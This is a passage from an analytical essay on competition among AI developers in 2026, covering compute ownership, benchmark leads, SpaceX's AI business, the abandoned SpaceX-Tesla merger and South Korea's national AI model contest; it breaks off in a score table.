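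Microsoft puts AI in front of many more people than choose its assistants. In October 2025, it told investors that 900 million people a month used AI features in its products, while 150 million used its Copilot assistants. Control of Windows hasn't protected its search engine, Bing, either. *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that American visits to Bing fell 50 percent in a year while visits to ChatGPT rose 48 percent.

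Claude has grown mostly through people seeking it out. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that its visits rose 540 percent, with 73.6 percent arriving directly and only 0.46 percent coming from paid advertising. The share of new users who were still there six months later rose from 25 to 45 percent. This suggests that people value the product, though Claude started from a small base, and some direct visitors may have first heard of it from an employer.

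None of these figures separates the effect of a distribution channel from that of a better model. Google improved Gemini while placing it in more products, and an assistant that people seek out may be popular because of its model, price or interface. People also have less reason to settle on one assistant than on one search engine. In a small survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6 percent of respondents used a single AI platform, so most could compare the assistant that came with their phone with at least one other.

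## Measurements of compute, model capability and how long leads last

Comparing estimates of computing capacity with scores on standard tests can show whether the groups with the most hardware also have the best models. Unlike usage figures, these measures don't depend on the reach of an owner's products.

### Who owns the chips

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have, so the research group Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied and divides them among the buyers. It then converts each type of chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing their peak number of 8-bit calculations per second. Google's seventh-generation chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

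The hardest step is dividing up Nvidia's chips among its customers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them spends. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates of each customer's spending and checks them against the companies' capital spending. For 2025 it attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta and 9 percent each to Amazon and Google. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median, with a range that covers 90 percent of the outcomes.

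At the end of 2025 Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, the chips Google designs itself, accounted for almost 4 million of that. Microsoft was second with just under 3.5 million H100 equivalents. Chinese companies together held about 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

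Epoch AI has published two estimates of the combined share of world AI compute held by Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. A newsletter gave about two-thirds, up from roughly 60 percent at the start of 2024. A data release gave 71 percent for the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent. Revised estimates probably explain the difference, because the starting figure is higher too. I would use the 71 percent figure because it comes with a date and a description of the data. The gap between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty. The 90 percent range for Google's chips alone runs from 4.25 million to 5.85 million, a spread of about 8 percent of the world total.

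H100 equivalents are based on peak speed, which leaves out a chip's memory and how fast it moves data. Both matter a great deal when a model is answering users, so Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. The totals also include chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Of about 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, around 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

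### What the AI laboratories use

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, mostly from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories share them with the rest of the company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using for research, training and serving users in December 2025.

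| Developer | Kind of owner | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Focused developer | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Digital group | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Focused developer | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Digital group | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX (then xAI) | Industrial conglomerate since February 2026 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

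Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its AI laboratory probably had no more than OpenAI did. The ranges for the laboratory and OpenAI overlap so much that either could have had more. SpaceX's low figure is not evidence about conglomerates, because xAI had not yet joined one.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out how the 5 million chips shrink to 1.58 million. About 69 percent of Google's chips were running, or 3.4 million. Alphabet's finance chief had said that roughly half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents capacity to customers and also runs Gemini for businesses. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half. DeepMind's share of the whole is then

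0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

The two guesses are the least reliable part of the estimate, and the true share could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds. Epoch attributes about half of Meta's running chips to the company's AI laboratory. Meta uses most of the rest to select the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, which earns it a great deal of money.

The estimate for OpenAI is firmer, because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch used that figure to estimate the number of chips, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave nearly the same result. The estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor. The memo implied that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while press reports put its cloud spending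 at only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or capacity that arrived late in the year may explain some of that gap.

Microsoft has been unusually open about how it rations chips. On an earnings call in January 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that new chips went first to Microsoft's Copilot products and then to its research teams, and that the Azure cloud business got the remainder. She said that Azure, which had grown 39 percent, would have grown more than 40 percent if it had received all the chips that arrived in the previous two quarters. This is an internal capital market that allocates chips instead of money, and it has the same difficulty, because Azure's lost sales are visible within months but nobody can tell for years whether the research was worth them.

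Microsoft has favoured its own research but has not yet reached the frontier. Epoch AI considers Google's and Meta's laboratories much more advanced than Microsoft's and Amazon's, although Microsoft and Amazon own more chips than Meta. A group's total stock of chips is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its models.

Ownership may still make compute cheaper. Epoch cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's newest chips cost 44 percent less per hour to own and run than Nvidia chips of similar speed. Google also pays no profit margin to a cloud company. Epoch estimates that DeepMind's compute costs less than half of what an outside customer pays to rent Nvidia hardware. This advantage comes from designing chips rather than from owning many kinds of business. Anthropic rents Google's chips, so it presumably gets part of the saving.

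Renting compute has not kept the focused developers small. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Even so, all five developers together probably used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, leaving plenty for them to bid for.

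### The best models in 2026

Two indexes each combine many tests into one score. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The other index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, 60 percent of the score depends on private questions or answers, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the test.

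The Epoch scores below are for models released by mid-June, and the Artificial Analysis scores date from 27 October to 18 November. The two scales are unrelated, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Developer | Kind of owner | Epoch index, to mid-June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Focused | 161 (Claude Fable 5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November) |
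| OpenAI | Focused | 161 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November) |
| Google | Digital group | 155 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November) |
| Meta | Digital group | 155 (Muse Spark) | No higher than 50 (27 October) |
| Alibaba | Digital group | 153 (Qwen3.7-Max) | No higher than 50 (27 October) |
| Z.ai | Focused | 153 (GLM-5.2) | 32 (GLM-5.3, 27 October) |
| Moonshot | Focused | 151 (Kimi K2.6) | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, 27 October) |
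| DeepSeek | Focused | 150 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 27 October) |
| SpaceX | Industrial conglomerate | 149 (Grok 4.3 Beta) | No higher than 50 (27 October) |

Focused developers held the top two places in both columns. They also held the top two on Epoch's index in the autumn, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later. But other focused developers were near the bottom, and the only industrial conglomerate was last in June.

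Google recovered quickly. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index at the end of September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth new model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

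Google led briefly between those two releases. On 28 October, a day after the new version of the index appeared, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Only selected users had access to it at the time. Anthropic took the lead 12 days later, on 9 November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A one-point lead is also close to the noise, since the scores of both Carbon and Opus 5.5 had risen by a point by mid-November.

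Scores on Artificial Analysis' index are comparable only within one version of the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 at its release on 3 September, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The same model scored 53 at the end of September and 57 a month later because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

Which model leads also depends on the subject. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index overall, while Claude Fable 5.1 led at software engineering. On the October index, Meta's Muse Wonder scored highest on a test of reading complicated documents, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led one of the coding tests.

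OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a trial version of Artificial Analysis' test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 75, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). An industrial conglomerate might expect to do best on physical tasks, but the test covers only language models, so it does not show who builds the best robots.

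### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Google's leads were shorter. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025 and lost it 16 days later to OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days, from 18 November 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Including Carbon's 12 days on the other index, Google took the lead three times in these records, and each time a focused developer took it back within a month.

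Measuring leads by model understates how long a developer can stay ahead, because its next model may replace its last one at the top. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the best public model from December 2025 until at least the middle of June 2026, through four releases. But the margins were often tiny. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 against 161.0 for Claude Fable 5, and the 90 percent range for each is more than ten points wide.

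The time followers take to catch up is perhaps a better measure, since it doesn't depend on who is ahead by a fraction of a point. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, reached a score that rivals had first passed two weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark was about four months behind. Grok 4.3 Beta came out in April with a score that OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed eight months before. Since January 2026, models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

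Whether such gaps are shrinking depends on the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top models as narrowing and the gap between American and Chinese models as almost closed. But when Artificial Analysis switched to its new index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight (downloadable) model grew from 3 points to 12. That figure counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released it for download. The best models already available for download were 26 points behind. Kimi lagged most on expert-level questions and scientific research tasks. Easier or more familiar tests may have made the followers look closer than they were.

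The price of a given score falls quickly. On 17 November OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months old, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Sol was only three points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, which had led the index until eight days earlier, and its cost was roughly an eighth of Carbon's standard cost. That week, the models with the highest score for their cost all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Any advantage Google had from its cheaper chips had not yet appeared in what customers paid for a given level of ability.

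The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen too. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4's score using about 4 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much. DeepSeek had the advantage of coming five months later, but a group can't rely on a large stock of chips to protect a lead at any fixed level of ability.

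### What so few developers can show

If the kind of owner made no difference and the developers were ranked at random, the two focused developers among the five American ones would still take the top two places one time in ten. Among all nine developers in the table, five of which are focused, focused developers would take the top two places about 28 percent of the time. These chances are too high for the rankings to be strong evidence that focus helps. The many model releases do not make up for the small number of developers, because a company's successive models share staff, methods and data.

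OpenAI also began building large language models years before SpaceX had an AI division, so its place may reflect its head start. The two leading focused developers depend on renting chips that digital groups own, which makes them an imperfect example of doing without a conglomerate.

The sample can rule out some strong claims. A developer doesn't need a diversified owner to reach the frontier, because Anthropic and OpenAI got there without one. Owning the most compute doesn't guarantee first place, or Google would have held it for longer. A smaller advantage from diversification, perhaps a month or two, could easily go undetected in these data.

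### Whether AI-assisted research could make leads last

Past leads may be a poor guide to how long future ones last if AI starts doing much of the research. A developer with the best model could use it to build the next one faster, and the one after that faster still, until followers could not catch up. A conglomerate that got ahead at the right moment, for instance by moving chips from its other businesses, might then stay ahead permanently.

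In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published some of the best evidence on how fast models are improving. With access to internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence because it could help other developers speed up too. In a second report that month, METR found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months.

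A faster pace does not by itself make a lead permanent. If two developers each gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index and one is 4 points ahead, the follower reaches the leader's current score in about three and a half months. If AI then doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year while the follower stays at 14, the gap after a year is 18 points, and the follower needs more than 15 months to cover it. But if the follower's pace also doubles three months after the leader's, the gap stops growing at 7.5 points. The follower can cover that in just over three months at its new pace, slightly less time than before.

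A lead lasts only if the leader remains faster, and followers have ways to prevent that. They can use the leader's models in their own research as soon as those models are public. If leaders start to hold back their best models for longer, followers will have to wait longer to use them.

None of this favours conglomerates in particular. METR's evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which focuses on AI, so if AI-assisted research does make a lead last, the first to benefit might well be a company with no other business. The tasks that matter most here are AI research tasks. Every developer has plenty of those, and owning a shipyard or a satellite network would add few more.

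The better argument for large groups is that they may be able to redirect compute to their AI laboratories. If AI can do the work of researchers, the number of experiments a laboratory can run may become the main limit on its progress. At the end of 2025, Google was running about twice as many chips as DeepMind used, and could in principle give its laboratory more of them without waiting for a new data centre. It would have to break commitments to cloud customers or take chips away from advertising, and both would be expensive. A focused developer would have to rent chips from another company when everyone else would want them too.

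So far, faster progress has not come with longer leads. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. No model released since then has led for as long as GPT-4 did. This is a weak test of whether AI doing research would lengthen leads, because Epoch links the acceleration to new training methods instead. Public scores also miss any lead a developer has in unreleased models.

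## SpaceX, xAI and Tesla

SpaceX is the closest thing to a direct test of the case for industrial conglomerates, because no other developer of frontier models shares an owner with a rocket factory and a satellite network. When SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, xAI had owned the social network X for less than a year and was struggling to keep up with the leading laboratories. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) described xAI's results as mixed and noted that antisemitic answers and sexualised images from Grok had overshadowed its technical progress.

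SpaceX explained the purchase in its *S-1* (2026), the first version of its prospectus. It believed that reusable rockets and large-scale satellite manufacturing would let it put AI computers into orbit quickly and at reasonable cost. The official case therefore depended on orbital data centres, which nobody had yet built at scale.

### The flotation and Cursor

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June. The offering raised about $85.7 billion net, according to the company's second-quarter results (SpaceX, 2026). Two weeks after the listing, SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds at an average interest rate of just under 6 percent and used part of the money to repay a $20 billion bridge loan.

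Days after the flotation, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, whose coding tool gives it programmers' feedback and a customer base. It had secured the option in April, according to Rallies' *SpaceX to Spend $60 Billion on AI Coding Startup Cursor*, and was paying the $60 billion in its own shares. If it had walked away, it would have owed a $10 billion fee, according to The Executive Brief's *SpaceX inks $60B Cursor buy*. SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion at its flotation, so the purchase diluted existing shareholders by less than 3 percent. Any AI developer with a high enough valuation could have paid in the same way, so the deal depended more on SpaceX's share price than on its range of businesses.

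### Who paid for the data centres

SpaceX divides its accounts into Space (rockets), Connectivity (mostly Starlink) and AI, which includes X and which SpaceX renamed Super Intelligence in the autumn. The third-quarter figures for revenue and total capital spending come from Gerut (2026), *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, and the AI capital spending figure comes from EconoTimes (2026), *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*.

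| Billions of dollars | Apr–Jun 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| AI operating result | −1.52 | −2.47 | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| Connectivity operating result | 0.92 | 1.19 | 1.66 | 2.37 |
| AI capital spending | 0.75 | 7.72 | 15.83 | 16.44 |
| Total capital spending | 2.83 | 10.11 | 18.37 | 19.6 |

The 2025 column combines figures for two companies that were still separate. AI's share of their combined capital spending had already grown from about a tenth in 2023 to three-fifths in 2025, according to figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What's Really Coming Next* (2026). The share reached 84 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

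Before the AI segment's revenue took off, its operating losses exceeded Connectivity's earnings, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were twice as large. In the first half of 2026, SpaceX's operations brought in $3.5 billion in cash, about an eighth of its $28.5 billion in capital spending. Starlink was therefore probably not the main source of money for AI, although Tunguz, a venture capitalist, wrote that Starlink "funds the enterprise".

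Each segment's earnings before depreciation, interest and share-based pay, minus its own capital spending, roughly measure what it could spare. For that half-year, Connectivity, which includes Starlink, had a surplus of about $2.0 billion. Space had a shortfall of $2.8 billion and AI a shortfall of $23.0 billion, so Connectivity's surplus would not have covered even the Space shortfall.

New shareholders and lenders covered the rest. SpaceX ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities, enough for about five quarters of spending at the third-quarter rate. Headquarters was mostly allocating investors' money rather than moving profits between divisions. Starlink may still have helped indirectly, since a company with a profitable satellite business probably finds it easier to sell shares and bonds. Lenders became less keen over the summer, however. By August, according to Tunguz, the 30-year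 bonds had fallen to about 90 cents on the dollar. He still thought the flotation had given SpaceX a great advantage in its cost of capital, but he questioned whether that advantage would last long enough for its AI business to catch up with its rivals.

### What the AI segment sells

Advertising on X brought in $538 million of the AI segment's $7.56 billion in third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes reports that SpaceX attributed the segment's revenue growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the Cursor purchase and greater use of Grok, without giving a figure for each.

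In May, Anthropic signed the largest known contract, agreeing to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centres, with a lower fee for the first two months. If it paid the full rate from July to September, it supplied $3.75 billion, or about half of the segment's revenue. Google, Cursor's customers, Grok's users and X's subscribers would then account for most of the rest.

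At the full rate, Anthropic's contract would be worth roughly $45 billion over three years. But in its second-quarter results, SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from all the cloud agreements it had signed. That figure excludes any period that either side can cancel, so most of the expected rent is not guaranteed.

Leasing looks like a profitable use of scope if SpaceX can build data centres faster than other companies and sell the capacity it doesn't need. On the company's August earnings call, the finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said that new spending on compute was paying for itself in less than a year (SpaceX, 2026). The segment as a whole fell far short of that, earning $1.1 billion in the second quarter before depreciation and share-based pay and losing $1.3 billion after them. But some of the new equipment was not yet running, and some served Grok, which Johnsen presumably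 left out of his claim. The small operating profit in the third quarter is better evidence that the leases make money.

The other reading is that SpaceX leased out its chips because Grok could not use them as well as Claude could. In the first quarter of 2026, before the leases, SpaceX had 1 gigawatt of capacity, and its AI segment took in $475 million in revenue outside advertising. Anthropic's full rate for part of that capacity is about eight times as much per quarter. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SpaceX used many of its chips to train models that had not yet earned anything. But a gap this large is hard to explain unless customers valued Claude much more than Grok.

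Both readings can be true, since the leases are profitable largely because a rival has a better use for the chips. If so, the AI segment's profit is a return on building data centres, and investors can learn little from it about Grok, whose own profit or loss SpaceX doesn't report.

Leasing could still help Grok. On the August call, Musk said that perhaps 10 percent of the company's compute would go to training Grok, and he expected that share to fall. He also expected total capacity to exceed 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and to be closer to 10 than to 5 by the end of 2027. If he is right, the compute for training Grok could grow from 0.2 to nearly 1 gigawatt in a year, even if its share fell slightly. Rent from competitors would help pay for that growth. SpaceX might also be able to take back some capacity when a contract allows it, which a developer that rents its chips can't do. The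 drawback is that Anthropic and Google get to use most of the same data centres.

### Grok from version 4.3 to 4.6

Grok improved quickly after SpaceX began leasing out capacity. On the Artificial Analysis index in use that summer, Grok 4.3 scored 38, Grok 4.5 scored 56 in July and Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August (Artificial Analysis, *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026). That put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. In April, Grok had been about eight months behind by Epoch AI's measure.

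Grok 4.6 was also cheap, at $6 per million output tokens, against $25 for Claude Opus 5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Owning its data centres may have allowed SpaceX to charge less, but a latecomer also has reason to accept thin margins to win customers. Kimi K3, from the focused developer Moonshot, cost the same per completed task as Grok 4.6 and scored almost as well.

SpaceX soon fell behind. On the harder index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, SpaceX's best model was at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5, though the new tests may account for part of the change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also released stronger models in the meantime.

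The cause of the 18-point jump from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is hard to establish because SpaceX changed at least two things at once. Grok 4.5 used a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, the company's largest, which would have needed a great deal of compute. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that it was also the first model SpaceX trained with Cursor. SpaceX has not published a comparison with a model that had only one of these changes.

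The timing suggests that compute alone was not enough. SpaceX already had 1 gigawatt of capacity at the end of March, but Grok 4.3 was still well behind its rivals the following month. Training for that model probably began when SpaceX had less capacity, so the effect of the larger data centres may have appeared only in July.

Grok's strengths are compatible with a contribution from Cursor. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 did best at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and was level with the leaders on software tasks in a computer terminal. But it was also in the top two on a test of customer service for a bank, where programmers' feedback should matter less. Better general training, or skills that carry over from coding to other work, could explain both results. Grok 4.6 came only about five weeks after Grok 4.5, and SpaceX kept the price the same,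 which suggests further training rather than a larger model.

SpaceX and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 together under a contract, before SpaceX owned Cursor. The model came out in early July, and on 4 August Musk was still waiting for regulators to clear the purchase. The contract was unusual because Cursor's owners expected either $60 billion in shares or a $10 billion fee, so they may have shared more than an ordinary supplier would. But it supports Teece's point that sharing an input doesn't always require a common owner. Peers, a columnist at The Information, thought SpaceX was late with a coding model, so Cursor helped it enter a market where competitors were already strong.

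### Rockets, satellites, cars and chips

Musk's other claims concern the physical businesses, where an industrial conglomerate should have most to offer.

Musk told analysts that a small part of what SpaceX had learned from rockets brought "tremendous benefits" when applied to data centres, and that the company was adding compute at a faster rate than anyone else. Its capacity grew 3.5-fold in the year to June 2026, from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI, which rents its data centres, grew almost as fast in 2025, from about 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts by its own figures. Much of SpaceX's growth also came before or just after the merger, when rocket engineers would have had little time to make a difference, although Musk could have shared staff between his companies earlier. SpaceX may have an engineering advantage, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of the money spent.

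Musk said that Grok 5, which he expected by the end of 2026, would train on all the data SpaceX had produced in almost 25 years and become "by far the best engineer". This is the case's clearest example of a captive problem stream, and the hardest for a rival to copy. Testing whether the data gives Grok 5 an edge would require comparing it with the same model trained without that data. A high score alone wouldn't show this, because Grok 5 will presumably also have more compute and Cursor's data. SpaceX's records might well improve Grok's rocket design without improving its general ability. Bloomberg's private archive gave BloombergGPT a lead on some financial tasks, but a stronger general model overtook it on others within months.

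Both Musk and Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, expect AI and robots to use large amounts of bandwidth, which would bring Starlink more customers. In that case AI would help the satellite business, as it already helps advertising on X. SpaceX rebuilt its advertising system to use AI, and advertising revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters, but better-targeted advertisements don't make Grok more capable.

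Tesla's humanoid robots and driverless cars need AI, so Tesla would be a customer for Grok. Grok could also learn from Tesla's recordings of roads and factories, but there is no published evidence that it has. The robot experiments in the research literature measure physical tasks, not general ability.

SpaceX and Tesla are working together on a chip factory in Texas called Terafab. Google's experience suggests that designing its own chips can save a developer a lot of money. But in August Musk told analysts that SpaceX would build only on Nvidia's hardware because he considered it the best, so any gain from the group's own chips is still to come.

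**Data centres in orbit.** SpaceX plans to start launching AI satellites called Starmind in 2027, each built around an Nvidia computer. Space offers steady sunlight and no local opposition, and SpaceX can launch at cost. But orbital data centres help mainly when power and land are the bottleneck. Musk told analysts that the limiting factor was computer memory, whose output was growing by about 20 percent a year while demand was growing by 200 percent. He also planned to have far more power and cooling on the ground than his chips could use. If he is right about both, orbital data centres won't give Grok more chips for some time. They could matter later if demand for power outgrows what can be supplied on the ground.

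By the autumn of 2026, the fast construction of data centres was the only one of these links that had produced something Grok could use, and SpaceX was renting most of that computing capacity to other developers.

### The talks with Tesla

On 20 October, Musk confirmed that SpaceX and Tesla had each formed a committee of directors to consider a merger. He couldn't take part because he had an interest in both companies, but he called the merger a good idea. *A SpaceX-Tesla megamerger could benefit both companies and Elon Musk's personal fortune* (Condon, 2026) lists Musk's reasons. Tesla needs AI for its robots and cars, a satellite connection could help cars drive themselves, both companies are involved in Terafab, and Tesla could use data centres in orbit if SpaceX succeeds in building them. *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) adds cooperation on software.

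The companies were already cooperating without a merger, on AI chips and on a possible flying car. A merger would make it easier to move money, staff and data between them, which matters most for data that are hard to price, such as Tesla's driving recordings. In arguing publicly for a merger, Musk didn't say which gains the companies couldn't get through contracts.

Condon also pointed to Musk's personal interest. Under the pay plan that Tesla approved in 2025, potentially worth a trillion dollars, many of his targets would automatically count as met after certain mergers, including delivering 20 million vehicles and deploying a million robots. This gave Musk a reason to favour the merger unrelated to better AI, though it doesn't show that the merger was a bad idea. Condon mentioned political risk too. Democrats who think Musk has too much power could go after SpaceX's federal contracts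 or Tesla's driver-assistance software, and in a merged company trouble for either business could reduce the money available for AI.

Investors at first liked the plan. On the day after Musk's announcement, SpaceX's shares rose by as much as 8 percent and Tesla's by 3.5 percent. *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in the weeks after the announcement, Tesla gained nearly 14 percent while SpaceX lost about 6 percent. This divergence fits better with investors expecting SpaceX to overpay than with them mainly expecting better AI, which should have kept both stocks rising.

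*Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Tesla's shareholders would probably have wanted a premium of around 20 percent. They had a strong bargaining position because the deal needed a majority of all Tesla's shares, far more than Musk held. A deal had still seemed close at the end of November, when *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) cited another Journal report that the companies could agree on an all-share merger by the end of the year.

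The committees gave up on the merger on 7 December. Tesla opened more than 12 percent lower and SpaceX 2.6 percent lower (Berkowitz, 2026, *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*). Measured from the previous close, Tesla lost about $195 billion in market value and SpaceX about $47 billion. If the merger would only have transferred money from SpaceX's shareholders to Tesla's, SpaceX should have gained when it failed. Its shares rose by as much as 3.5 percent that morning, but then fell back. Some investors may therefore have expected the merger to create value, though not necessarily through better AI.

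SpaceX said it would continue with its "stand-alone strategy". Berkowitz thought the announcement might be a bargaining move, and Primack (2026) gave a similar warning the same day in the Axios article *Don't count out the SpaceX-Tesla merger*.

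## Industrial groups that build AI

SpaceX changed so much in 2026 that it is hard to tell which change improved Grok. South Korea offers a better comparison because its government has run a contest between AI developers with different kinds of owners. Units of two chaebol, SK and LG, competed with the internet company Naver and several smaller firms under the same rules and with public support.

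### The Korean contest

South Korea's science ministry launched its national AI model project in June 2025. It wanted a Korean model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as an elimination contest. Fifteen consortiums applied and five got in. About every six months the ministry would compare the models, drop the weakest team and pass its resources to the others, until two remained at the end of 2026.

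The ministry promised the five teams a combined 200 billion won (about $150 million), The Korea Times reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). It rented chips equivalent to about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It also bought books, news articles and broadcast video, which all the teams shared. As a supplier, SK Telecom got no public chips at first, but it planned to use its own cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia B200s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*. Kan and colleagues put the whole public budget at about $350 million, which is tiny by American laboratories' standards.

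LG won the first round of South Korea's national AI foundation model race in January 2026, scoring 90.2 out of 100 against an average of 79.7. It scored highest in all three parts, which were benchmark tests, expert review and user trials (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*). NC AI, which belongs to a games company, finished last.

The ministry then disqualified Naver as well, although its scores were good enough to go through. Contestants had to train every part of their model from scratch, and Naver, the contest's only large internet company, had used components from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. The disqualification is therefore weak evidence of how good Naver's model was.

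Naver, NC AI and Kakao, another internet company, all declined to compete for the vacant place. It went to Motif Technologies, a start-up about a year old that had fewer than 30 employees and had raised only $17 million.

The second round, in August, nearly reversed the order. The table shows the ministry's marks, from 최, 안 and 서's *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (2026), alongside the same models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index, from Kim's *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (2026).

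| Team leader | Kind of owner | Standard tests (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Industrial conglomerate | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
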